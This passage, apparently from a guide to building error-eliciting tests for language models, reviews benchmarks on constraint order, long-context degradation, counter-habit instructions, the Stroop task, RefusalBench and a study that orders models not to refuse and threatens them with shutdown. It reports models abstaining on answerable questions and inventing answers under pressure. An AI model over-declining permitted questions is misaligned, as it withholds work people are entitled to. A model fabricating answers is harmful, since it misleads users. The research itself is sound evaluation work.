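| Length | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| How the answer starts or ends | 62.9 | 57.4 |
| Content | 81.2 | 74.6 |
| All constraints (per-constraint rate) | 53.3 | 61.0 |
| Strict pass rate | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The overall gain of about 8 points from hard-to-easy ordering includes very large gains for two types of constraint and losses for two others. Length was among the hardest types, yet moving it to the front hardly helped. Because Zeng and colleagues measured difficulty by type, the same few types always came first in the hard-to-easy lists. The benefit may therefore come from stating the language and punctuation rules early and have little to do with difficulty.

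The bias towards early or late items also differs between models. Llama 3 8B was one of two small Llama models that favoured late words in the experiment by Li and colleagues, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B favoured early ones, according to Kutomanov. Zeng's results for Llama 3 8B fit that only partly. When the easy constraints moved towards the end, the model followed format rules more often (78 percent instead of 71) and keyword rules too (77 instead of 69), but it did worse on content and on how the answer starts or ends. Its bias may depend on the kind of constraint. In a pilot by Chen and colleagues, which tested 20 sets of six constraints in all 720 possible orders, the best position also varied between types of constraint within a model, as well as between the three small models tested.

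A tester can shuffle independent constraints between runs to find out whether a failure depends on their position, but must leave the steps of a chain in order.

### Branching workflows with tools

*CCR-Bench* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a March preprint from China Mobile, tested control flow in tasks closer to office work. Seventy of its 174 tasks are workflows, such as booking a flight, or puzzles, such as finding a way through a maze. Some workflows branch on a condition. In others, the model must work out for itself that it needs to start a second workflow and then return to the first.

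Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the eight models, with 84 percent of individual actions correct and 70 percent of tasks entirely successful. GPT-4.1 was close behind on actions, with 80 percent correct, but succeeded on only 53 percent of tasks. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's task success rate from 16 to 39 percent. Models did worse on workflows that contained another workflow, though there were only 19 of these.

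The workflows in CCR-Bench take several turns and use software tools, so their failures could come from the conversation or a tool call. Another part of the benchmark is closer to a single-turn test, with 64 writing instructions that each interweave two to six constraints on content and format. Models met 63 to 78 percent of the individual constraints, but no model's strict pass rate exceeded 17 percent.

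### Grading errors that spread

Suppose the gardening club has a four-step procedure for answering a member who gives up her plot:

1. Work out when her thirty days' notice ends.
2. If it ends before the new club year starts on 3 April, charge her nothing for that year. Otherwise charge her £12.
3. Subtract the charge from her £50 deposit.
4. Sign the letter with the current treasurer's name.

She wrote on 3 March, so her notice ends on 2 April and she should get back £50. The model counts one day too many and does everything else properly:

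| Criterion | Depends on | Reference answer | Model's answer | Mark against the reference | Mark given the earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. End of notice | – | 2 April | 3 April | Fail | Fail |
| 2. Charge | 1 | £0 | £12 | Fail | Pass |
| 3. Refund | 2 | £50 | £38 | Fail | Pass |
| 4. Signature | – | Current treasurer | Current treasurer | Pass | Pass |

A flat rubric gives the answer one out of four, which suggests three separate mistakes. ComplexBench's rule for chains would give it zero, because a "no" for the date would also fail every later step, including the signature. That rule keeps a model from getting credit for lucky results after an error, but it makes the double counting worse. The rule would work better here if the tester recorded that the signature doesn't depend on the date.

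A good solution is to do what maths teachers do and give marks for correct working after an early slip. Before running the model, the tester notes what each criterion depends on. After the run, the tester marks every criterion against the reference answer. For each failure, the tester then works out what the step should have produced from the model's own earlier result. If the model produced exactly that, the failure is inherited. This answer contains one original error and two inherited failures. It still fails the strict test, because the letter offers the member £12 too little.

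If the letter gave only the £38 refund, the tester couldn't tell whether the model got the date wrong or got it right and then chose the wrong branch. The prompt should therefore ask for the end date and the charge as well. A control version that supplies the date of 2 April would show whether the model can choose the right branch when it doesn't have to calculate the date.

A grader who looked only at the refund would miss an error in the other direction. If the model had ended the notice on 1 April, it would still have charged nothing and refunded £50. The tester can add a second version in which the member writes on 4 March. Her notice then ends on 3 April, the charge is £12 and the refund is £38. A model that counts one day too few, or that never charges anyone, gets that refund wrong.

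## Experiments that vary the length and content of the sources

Documents usually account for most of the tokens in a long prompt, and they can make a task harder in several ways. There may be too much text, the evidence may be badly placed, or other passages may look so much like the evidence that the model picks the wrong one. Adding a document often changes all of these at once, so a careful experiment is needed to separate their effects.

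### From "lost in the middle" to "context rot"

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported that models from six families found a fact more reliably near the start or end of a prompt than in the middle. The RULER benchmark (2024) showed that models could use far less text than their advertised context windows suggested. When NoLiMa (2025) removed the words that a question shares with its evidence, accuracy fell faster as the prompt grew.

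Also in 2025, Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, tested 18 production models on prompts of 10,000 to 500,000 tokens. None retrieved facts reliably across its whole advertised context window, according to Eliav's review of the literature. Chroma called this decline "context rot".

Newer models can handle longer prompts, though some still fail abruptly. *ATLAS* (2026) scored 26 models on prompts of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models' scores fell by roughly the same amount each time the length doubled. Beyond that, some models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, had no sudden drop, but GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 points to 7.0 between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38 and 44 percent at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71 to 60 percent,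 but the change was not statistically significant.

Testing only the recall of stated facts can make recent models look better than they are. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on recall, tracking a changing state and learning a pattern from the prompt. Scores on the last two tasks fell as prompts got longer, and they differed between models that had similar recall scores. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic prompts at about 128,000 tokens. Frontier models did well on several of the basic tasks, but their scores fell sharply when the tasks got harder.

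Most of the early studies let length and content change together, so they can't show which one lowered the scores. Studies that use documents at their natural length have the same problem. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (Wang, Min and Zou, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5 7B's reading comprehension score fell from 0.56 to 0.30 as the text grew from 40 to 50 percent of its context window. But the longer samples were different stories with different questions, so some of the drop may come from harder questions.

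### Filler with nothing in it

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that length itself is harmful. The researchers split short problems into evidence and a question, then put filler between the two. The problems covered school arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, Python functions and adding three numbers from a list of 50. The researchers kept the evidence in one piece at the start of the prompt to make it easy to find.

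The main experiment tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on prompts padded with Paul Graham's essays. In some runs the model had to copy the evidence and the question word for word, and in others it had to solve the problem. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2 percent lower than without the essays.

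The essays could have been distracting, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. With 30,000 spaces, both models still lost at least 7 percent on every task. Moving the evidence to just before the question didn't prevent substantial losses. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model had to find x3, given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. It correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it couldn't answer because it didn't have the value of x2.

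Finally, the researchers masked the filler, hiding it from attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text. The model could then use only the text it would have had in the short prompt, but the question was still just as far from the evidence. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler. The columns for the closed models use spaces as filler because the researchers couldn't mask text inside those models.

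| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, masked | Mistral 7B, masked | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | −50.0 | −34.0 | 0 | 0 |
| School arithmetic | −19.6 | −15.1 | −7.0 | +6.2 |
| Multiple choice | −21.1 | −11.8 | −1.0 | −3.9 |
| Python functions | −50.0 | −7.9 | −3.1 | −1.8 |

The larger models lost much less, and Gemini even improved at arithmetic. (Du and colleagues also tested a Claude model, but two of its four rows of results are identical and the paper gives two different version numbers for it, so those figures need checking.)

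The copying test only partly supports the claim of perfect retrieval. A model that copies the evidence correctly in one run may still fail to use it properly in another, when it is solving the problem. Du and colleagues also ran the test only on the two small models.

Masking also looks suspicious, because it should have helped if it only removed a distraction. Instead, Llama lost 19.4 percent on the Python tasks with visible spaces but 50 points with masked filler.

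### Filler that competes with the evidence

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, attributes the errors to content instead. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu kept the prompt's length and this sentence's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler was more sentences about secret codes, each for a noun picked at random from a list of 51.

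With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5 1.5B still gave the right code 96 to 99 percent of the time. Masking the same filler lowered accuracy to between 48 and 54 percent. With competing filler, accuracy was 11 to 21 percent at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

The masking result is a serious problem for Du and colleagues' last experiment. If hiding the filler does far more harm than showing it, then masking can't be used to measure the effect of length. Liu attributes the harm to the long gap that masking leaves in the position numbers, a pattern absent from the model's training. That explanation is untested, but the comparison is convincing without it.

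Spaces aren't a clean control either. Qwen2.5 1.5B got 59.1 percent of multiple-choice questions right with no filler, 57.5 percent with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0 percent with the same number of tokens of spaces. Thousands of spaces in a row are an unusual input, so they may disrupt a model in ways that ordinary documents wouldn't.

Liu's account of competition relies on how attention works. A model gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. If the evidence has score $s^*$ and the other tokens have scores $s_j$, the evidence gets the share

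$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the evidence has an attention score 12 higher than each of 32,000 irrelevant tokens. Since $e^{12}$ is about 163,000, the evidence still gets 84 percent of the attention. A single distractor with the same score as the evidence would reduce that to 46 percent.

Across 126,473 trials on five models, the measured share of attention on the evidence explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much probability the correct code lost. Prompt length explained at most 8 percent. As Liu acknowledges, this shows only that attention predicts the loss, because nobody changed the attention directly.

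### Competition or contradiction?

The competing filler also makes Liu's result less striking because it often gives the river a different code. The filler draws from only 51 nouns, so a prompt of 32,000 tokens contains about 50 conflicting codes for the river on average. Liu describes nothing in the prompt that would identify the right code, so even a model that read the prompt perfectly would have to guess.

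The model's losses are roughly what guessing evenly among the codes would produce. At 8,000 tokens, the prompt should contain about 14 codes for the river, including the right one, so an even guess would give the right code 1/14 of the probability. In the median trial, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave it about 1/17 of the probability it had in the short prompt. At 32,000 tokens there are about 51 codes, and the probability fell by a factor of about 117. That drop is larger than even guessing would produce, but the accuracy of 11 to 21 percent is higher than even guessing would achieve.

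Similar sentences did little harm when they didn't contradict the evidence. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was between 97 and 100 percent without a rival code and between 25 and 52 percent with at least one. Liu couldn't test longer prompts without rival codes, because every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one. So the experiment mainly shows that contradictions are harmful when no rule resolves them. It gives little evidence on whether long lists of similar but compatible records confuse a model.

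The two papers also mostly test different kinds of task. In Liu's main experiment, the model has to look something up, while most of Du and colleagues' problems need some reasoning. Liu accepts that length could still hurt reasoning, and Liu's results don't explain why ordinary essays made Llama worse at problems it could copy out perfectly. Testing this would require reasoning problems with visible, neutral text at 30,000 tokens, but Liu's only test of this kind stops at about 4,000.

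Liu's five main models have at most 3 billion parameters each, and the only larger one, with 7 billion, appears only in the repeat of the masking experiment. A frontier model might ignore rivals that mislead a small one, or notice the contradiction and ask which code is current. Its reasoning might also degrade less over long texts, as the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 suggest. These experiments therefore can't settle the dispute for frontier models.

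### Similar material and larger models

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on larger models. Each prompt had 300 records and about 20,000 tokens, and only one record answered the question. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| The other records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
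| Unrelated filler | 100 | 100 |
| Same subject, different attribute | 100 | 100 |
| Same format, different entity | 88.9 | 96.7 |
| Entities with the same surname | 100 | 98.3 |

Records in the same format lowered scores the most, while shared surnames had little effect. But only Claude's drop of 11.1 points was significant, and its confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 22.2 points. These figures are consistent with four wrong answers out of 36. The experiment also included Gemma 3 12B, but the service rejected 96 percent of the calls.

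Ghaffari and colleagues explain such errors with a model in which the strongest distractor matters more than the average one. If each of *N* distractors independently has the same small chance, $1 - q$, of outscoring the evidence, the chance that none of them does is $q^N$. The formula for meeting every constraint in a list has the same form. To keep accuracy steady, the evidence's lead over a typical distractor has to grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{2 \log N}$. This growth is slow, so going from 100 distractors to 10,000 requires a lead only about 41 percent larger.

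Their own test of this on GPT-4o was small, with ten trials at each length. They hid a fact and several decoys in passages from a novel. GPT-4o answered all ten correctly with 100 sentences around the fact, and eight out of ten at each of the longer lengths (300, 500 and 1,000 sentences). Every wrong answer was one of the decoys. The formula predicts a continuing decline, but accuracy levelled off, perhaps because most of the added sentences were ordinary prose that didn't compete with the fact.

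Other experiments with matched lengths also find that competing material hurts performance. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026), a model recovered some answers when weaker competing passages replaced the strongest ones, with the same number of passages and nearly the same total length. Some of the filler in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) consisted of other questions. When the task was in the middle of the prompt, 76 percent of the wrong answers matched the answer to a filler question, compared with 22 percent when the task was at the end. In *MUDDLE* (2026), documents on the same topic hurt GPT-5 mini slightly more than random documents of equal length, which had almost no effect. *GraphNIAH* found no clear effect of filler type, but the types it names (essays, code and Wikipedia text) may not have competed much with the evidence.

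A small amount of distracting text may do most of the harm. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) suggests that removing 90 percent of the hard distractors may restore only a fraction of the lost accuracy, because the remaining ones still attract most of the attention. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), about 50 tokens of irrelevant text caused most of the drop in the probability of the right answer, and adding up to 300 made little further difference.

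For the larger models, these studies support expecting some extra errors from near-duplicates, but nothing like the collapse in Liu's experiment.

### Recall in an invented encyclopedia

Eliav's preprint, which includes the experiment with 80 rules, also reports tests of newer models on much longer prompts. The source is the Book of Veyra, a reference work about 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures. A program built the entries from tables of syllables and numbers, without a language model. Every name is unique, but many entries resemble each other because they share a discoverer or have similar founding years. The scored facts are almost impossible to guess.

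Eliav cut the book to six nominal lengths, from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, and laid it out as plain text, markdown, prose or tables. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash received all six lengths, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models received only those up to 128,000 tokens. Some questions asked for a fact in the book, some contained a false statement about an entry, and others asked for a fact that the book didn't give.

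Recall was between 98 and 100 percent for every model and format up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000, Haiku's recall fell to 38 percent with plain text but stayed between 82 and 87 percent with the other formats. At 512,000, Sonnet 5 scored 87 percent with plain text and 67 percent with markdown or prose, while Gemini Flash scored at least 93 percent with every format.

No format was best overall. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the same entries take up about 374,000 tokens as plain text and 512,000 as tables. Lengths are also hard to compare because Eliav asked different questions at each one. Gemini's recall with markdown seemed to rise from 90 to 100 percent between the two longest versions. On a fixed set of 20 questions asked at every length, recall was close to perfect at both, so the rise probably came from the different questions.

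None of the 5,760 answers to questions about missing facts contained an invented fact. This is encouraging, but declining to answer was always correct for these questions, so a model that declined every question would have done equally well.

Models often declined near the maximum length each could take. The table shows how often, in percent, models declined when a question contained a false statement, such as the wrong width for a star.

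| Model | 2,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 70 | 90 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 6 | 32 | 22 | 58 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 35 | 25 |
| Qwen 27B | 1 | 0 | 13 | 36 | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4 | 10 | 9 | 15 | – | – |

These answers, which Eliav calls refusals, are abstentions because they have nothing to do with safety. They are also errors, because the book gives the correct width. Models agreed with the false statement much less often, in at most 8.3 percent of answers for any combination of model, format and length.

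The increase is less uniform than Eliav's description of every model climbing towards its limit. Gemini abstained less at 512,000 tokens than at 256,000, and Qwen 35B's rate rose only to 15 percent. The wording of the question must also have mattered, not just the length or whether the model could find the fact. At 64,000 tokens, Haiku abstained on 70 percent of the questions with a false statement but answered at least 98 percent of the ordinary recall questions correctly.

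Abstentions can also account for much of an apparent loss of recall. Sonnet 5 missed 20 of 60 recall questions at 512,000 tokens with markdown, but in about 15 of those misses it said there wasn't enough information. A tester who counted only correct answers would mistake these abstentions for misreadings of the book.

### Many items or many tokens

A task that uses the whole prompt is also harder because every record adds work. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of items from the effect of total length. They tested 16 models in March 2026 on eight tasks, such as counting positive film reviews. They used only items that all the models had got right one at a time, and gave the models between 2 and 2,000 at once.

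Performance fell slowly at first and then sharply. With 1,000 items or more, no model got the total right more than 40 percent of the time. GPT-5 had the highest average over all tasks and sizes, 82 percent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 60 percent.

To test length separately, the researchers added a few repeated sentences about grass, sky and sun to every item. This raised the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates stayed about the same. The number of items correlated more strongly with success (−0.61) than length did (−0.37). When the number of items was fixed, length had no significant correlation with success.

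Small errors also add up over many items, as they do over many constraints. A model that gets every item right once on its own may still make occasional errors, so the results don't prove that the items interfere with one another.

The collapse at the largest sizes may also partly reflect the output limit of 20,000 tokens per answer, which leaves only 10 per item when there are 2,000 items. When Chen and colleagues asked for a result for each item, their software couldn't read nearly 30 percent of the outputs at that size. The padding was very easy to ignore, and they added it only for the open models and the cheaper closed ones. They also didn't test extremely long prompts, so length may matter more in those.

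Even so, a question about 200 short records is probably a better way to find errors than a question about one record in 200 pages. The prompt should ask for the result on each record as well as the total.

### Choosing the documents

Lengthening the prompt is a poor way to make most single-turn tests harder. The models Eliav tested looked up single facts almost perfectly in 64,000 tokens of similar entries. Much longer prompts cause failures, but in many of these the model abstains, so the tester can't tell whether it would have misread the documents. Prompts that long are also expensive to run and hard to check.

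Invented facts are a better start, because a model can't answer from memory if the people, places and numbers don't exist. Running the prompt once without its documents is a quick check, since the model should then be unable to find the right answer.

The gardening club could have 40 member records in the same layout, with a few that closely resemble the gardener's. Hundreds of near-duplicates probably aren't necessary if the first few cause most of the errors. Each near-duplicate must still differ from the evidence in a way that a careful reader can see.

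Superseded versions, such as the club's 2023 rules, work well if the prompt makes clear which version takes precedence. Otherwise the test repeats the flaw in Liu's competing filler and has no reference answer.

A tester can also make a prompt harder by spreading the evidence over several documents. Du and colleagues kept theirs in one piece to make it easy to find. For example, the notice period might be in the rules, the starting date in the letter, and the new treasurer's name in the minutes of a meeting. Each fact should have its own criterion.

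Two control versions then help to explain a failure. The first contains only the passages needed for the answer. It has to keep all of them, because shortening a prompt can remove evidence as well as distractors, and *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that these two changes can move the score in opposite directions. The second keeps the original length and the position of the evidence, but replaces the near-duplicates and old versions with ordinary, unrelated prose rather than blank space.

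If the model also fails on the short version, the extra documents aren't the main problem. If it fails only when the similar documents are present, they probably caused the error. If it passes the short version but fails both long ones, length or position is the more likely cause, and moving the evidence to another part of the prompt can help show which.

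## Experiments with unusual instructions and missing or false facts

A short prompt can produce errors by asking for something that goes against a habit the model picked up in training, or by removing or falsifying a fact that the answer depends on. Both kinds of prompt are easy to write, but it is harder to be sure that an apparent error isn't a reasonable response to a strange request.

### Instructions that go against training

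Companies train chat models partly on example answers, which tend to share conventions such as tidy formatting, commented code and correct facts. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) listed these conventions and reversed them to create *Inverse IFEval*, a benchmark of 1,012 questions of eight types, half in Chinese and half in English. Some ask for code without comments, text with deliberate mistakes, or advice without bullet points or paragraph breaks. Others ask for a wrong answer to an easy question, or contain a mistake that the model should correct.

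Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated more, and experts reviewed the results. Judge models did the grading and agreed with human experts 98 percent of the time in a validation test. These are some of the English scores, out of 100:

| Model | Overall | Faulty question | Unusual formatting | Deliberately wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 76 | 57 | 68 | 79 |
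| GPT-5 (high effort) | 74 | 60 | 73 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 53 | 57 | 86 |
| Claude 4 Opus (reasoning) | 67 | 30 | 47 | 90 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 | 66 | 72 | 33 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 54 | 6 | 58 | 58 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 40 | 35 | 22 | 22 |

The models have different weaknesses. Claude 4 Opus gave wrong answers on request 90 percent of the time but rarely corrected a faulty question, while gpt-oss-120b was much better at correcting faulty questions than at giving wrong answers on request. A prompt that exposes a habit one model can't override may therefore not work on another.

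Zhang and colleagues also compared these rankings with those on IFEval, an older benchmark of ordinary format constraints. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and second on both. Most other models changed rank, and the reasoning setting seems to explain a lot of this. Claude 4 Opus rose from fifth to third with reasoning on and fell from seventh to tenth with it off. Qwen3 235B Instruct, which doesn't reason before answering, dropped from fifth to 13th in the paper's chart, or to 15th in its text.

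Reasoning raised Qwen3 235B's overall score by 14 points in English and 27 in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons before answering can draft an answer, notice that it has followed an old habit, and fix it. But on faulty questions, the reasoning version scored far lower, with 6 in English and 17 in Chinese, compared with 35 and 45 without reasoning. The smaller Qwen3 30B showed the same pattern. Perhaps reasoning makes a model more likely to find some answer to a question even when it should object, though this can't be true of reasoning models in general, because o3-mini scored 63 on the same English questions.

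The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Zhang and colleagues compare these odd instructions to the puzzles in an IQ test and don't claim that anyone needs them in practice. But the basic problem persists in small models. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), small models still gave the usual correct answer to a familiar task when told to do something else.

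A control version without the unusual instruction is useful here too. For example, the gardening club might want its reply to start with the date and have no greeting. If the model keeps to the 120-word limit in the control version but exceeds it when given this instruction, the unusual instruction is interfering with an ordinary one.

### Instructions against a run of examples

A habit can also come from the conversation itself. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) began each conversation with an instruction, for example to answer every question with "USA". They then added 1 to 50 factual questions, each with a scripted reply that made the model appear to have answered "EU". Finally, they asked one more question and let the model write its own answer.

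They tested 13 models with 420 conversations per instruction. Some instructions called for a fixed phrase, and others for a fuller answer, such as a translation into Russian when the scripted replies were in French. The table shows how many contrary examples it took before a model followed its instruction half the time or less.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Fuller answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | More than 50 | 22 |
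| Llama 3.1 70B | 50 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | 1 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 2 |

(These numbers are coarse, because the researchers tested only twelve conversation lengths. A 22 means that the model crossed the line somewhere between 17 and 22.)

GPT-5.2 gave in to the examples almost at once when the task used a fixed phrase, but held out for 43 examples when it called for fuller answers. To find out why, Camassa and Shiller tried two more tasks on three models. One required the model to read each question but answer with a single word, and the results were as bad as for fixed phrases. The other required a few sentences on a set topic unrelated to the question, and the models resisted the examples at least as well as on the fuller tasks. This suggests that models are protected by variety in the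 earlier replies rather than by having to think about the question.

The content of an instruction strongly affects whether some models follow it. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87 percent of instructions to say things like "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round", but only 6 percent of instructions to say the opposite. Its average over all the fixed phrases was 49 percent, which implies roughly 59 percent for the neutral "USA". The figure of 16 examples therefore mixes instructions that the model rarely abandoned with others that it rarely followed.

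Reasoning helped a lot in the two models tested with and without it. GPT-5.2 went from 17 percent (10 percent in the paper's main table) to 64 percent on fixed phrases, and from 57 to 92 percent on fuller answers. With reasoning, its average never fell to half within 50 examples. Hermes 4 70B went from 2 to 68 percent on fixed phrases, though it sometimes reasoned its way to the right reply and then gave the wrong one.

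A model's predictions about its own behavior can be wrong, so asking it in advance what it will do can't replace a test. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction in only 14 percent of trials, but it normally followed it 99 percent of the time.

I would hesitate to call all of these failures errors, if the word means that the user got something they didn't want.

The user in these conversations has accepted "EU" up to 50 times without complaint, so a person in the model's place might well conclude that the instruction had lapsed. This also isn't a single-turn test, because the examples are scripted past replies, and examples pasted into one message may have a different effect. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) comes closer to that case by putting a single competing sentence after the instruction, and the models' behaviour depended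 on how that sentence related to the rule.

For the gardening club, the tester could include old letters that all begin with "Dear" and ask for a reply without a greeting. The tester should explain in the prompt that the letters are there for their tone and that the layout should follow the instruction. Running the prompt with zero, one, three and ten letters would show whether the examples make any difference.

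### Naming colours instead of reading words

The Stroop task, a psychology test from the 1930s, uses one of the strongest habits that people and language models share. The subject sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to say "blue". Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave the task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as images of word lists. The journal PNAS Nexus published the final version in June 2026. The accuracy on lists where every word and colour clashed, in percent, comes from Digital Today's *ChatGPT, Claude stumble in attention test, raising questions for AGI*:

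| Words in the list | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91 | about 76 |
| 10 | 57 | about 76 |
| 20 | 22 | about 76 |
| 40 | 15 | 24 |

TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test* puts human accuracy at around 95 percent. In lists that mixed matching and clashing words, the models' accuracy on the clashing words fell almost to zero. Dolan's *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (2026) gives lower figures for the longest lists, 1 percent for GPT-4o and 10 percent for Claude, which probably come from these mixed lists.

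As a control, the researchers replaced the words with coloured rows of the letter X. Accuracy was nearly perfect, so the models could see the colours and keep their place in the list. Their accuracy fell only when there were words to read. Recognising the task didn't prevent errors either. In a trial shown in PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the Stroop task without being told and still got only seven of ten colours right.

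The results are older than the publication date suggests. The preprint appeared in March 2025, and both main models are now long out of date. SciTechDaily reports similar patterns in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which are also 2025 models, but gives no figures for them.

The model's settings also affect the results. Patel told Dolan that models which write and run code tend to solve the task perfectly. He regards code and step-by-step reasoning as ways of dodging the test, much as a person could cheat by blurring their vision. That view makes sense for studying attention, but someone who just wants a list of colours won't mind how the model gets them, so an error test should use the settings that person would use.

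Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers, the type of network behind these models, are fundamentally limited in resolving conflicts like this one. Results from two models are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and Patel himself expects that more training data would let models handle longer lists.

### Altering a fact the answer needs

The other way to produce an error is to damage the evidence. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, did this to test grounded models, which answer from documents supplied with the question. (An unrelated benchmark with the same name looks at safety refusals on biology prompts.) For the single-document part, they started with 100 questions that all the frontier models in the study had answered correctly, so the original question couldn't explain a later failure. Language models then altered the question or the document in one of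 six ways:

- Ambiguity: a "bat" could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment.
- Contradiction: a company's revenue is both $10 million and $12 million.
- Missing information: the question asks for the chief executive's name, and the document doesn't give it.
- False premise: the question is about a company's Mars division, which doesn't exist.
- Wrong level of detail: the question asks for a city's average income, and the document gives two people's salaries.
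- Matters of opinion: the question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the document gives only their dimensions.

Each kind of flaw had three levels of severity. A careful reader could still answer the question at the mildest level, but the correct response at the other two was to abstain. The prompt included a code for each kind of flaw so that models could identify the problem. The final benchmark has 1,600 single-document questions and 1,506 multi-document questions.

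The test covered over 30 model variants. Claude 4 Sonnet did best on single documents, giving the right code for 73 percent of the questions on which it should have abstained. With several documents, its score fell to 36 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with 47 percent.

An abstention with the wrong code counts as a failure, so the models didn't necessarily invent an answer every time they failed. On single documents, for example, GPT-4o failed to abstain in only 4.3 percent of the cases where it should have, but it identified the right kind of flaw only 54.1 percent of the time. It also declined more than 60 percent of the questions it should have answered, an error that a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions would have missed.

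That 60 percent isn't its rate on ordinary questions either, because every answerable question had a mild flaw. Bad questions may also explain part of the result. A human expert checked a sample and rejected about 7 percent of the single-document questions and 12 percent of the others.

Larger models and more reasoning did not improve results here. Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet several extended-thinking budgets and found no improvement, in contrast to the large gains on contrary examples. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

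### An order to answer every question

Models in RefusalBench could always say that something was wrong. *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026), written by a single independent researcher, removed that option. It tested 11 models on 291 short tasks: 133 multiple-choice questions (some unanswerable), 33 ambiguous requests that called for a clarifying question, and 125 draft solutions to check for errors.

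In some runs, a final instruction ruled out the response that Kumar would score as correct. For the multiple-choice questions, it told the model to choose A, B, C or D and included the sentence "Do not refuse to answer or claim insufficient information." For the ambiguous requests, it forbade asking for clarification. For the draft solutions, it described the solution as correct and told the model not to claim otherwise.

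Some runs also threatened the model with something like shutdown or replacement. The threat alone made almost no difference. The threat and the order together cost eight of the 11 models between 12 and 30 percentage points. The order also lowered scores when it came with a harmless system prompt. Accuracy over all the tasks, in percent, was:

| Model | Without the order | With the order, no threat |
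|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4 | 57.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.3 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.6 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8 | 63.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.7 | 76.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.5 | 82.4 |

Kumar counts eight models as affected by the order alone, but only seven meet the stricter threshold of 0.0045 that the paper uses for the runs with threats, because Gemma 3 27B's drop has a p-value of 0.015.

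Only 19,206 of the study's 67,221 graded answers came from prompts that contained the order, so its size is a bit misleading. The accuracy figures pool three kinds of task, so they aren't rates of invention. The clearest evidence of invention comes from the unanswerable multiple-choice questions, where DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 100 percent correct to 15.7 percent under the order and the threat, while its accuracy on answerable questions stayed intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 33.3 percent. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 51 unanswerable questions, each asked three times.

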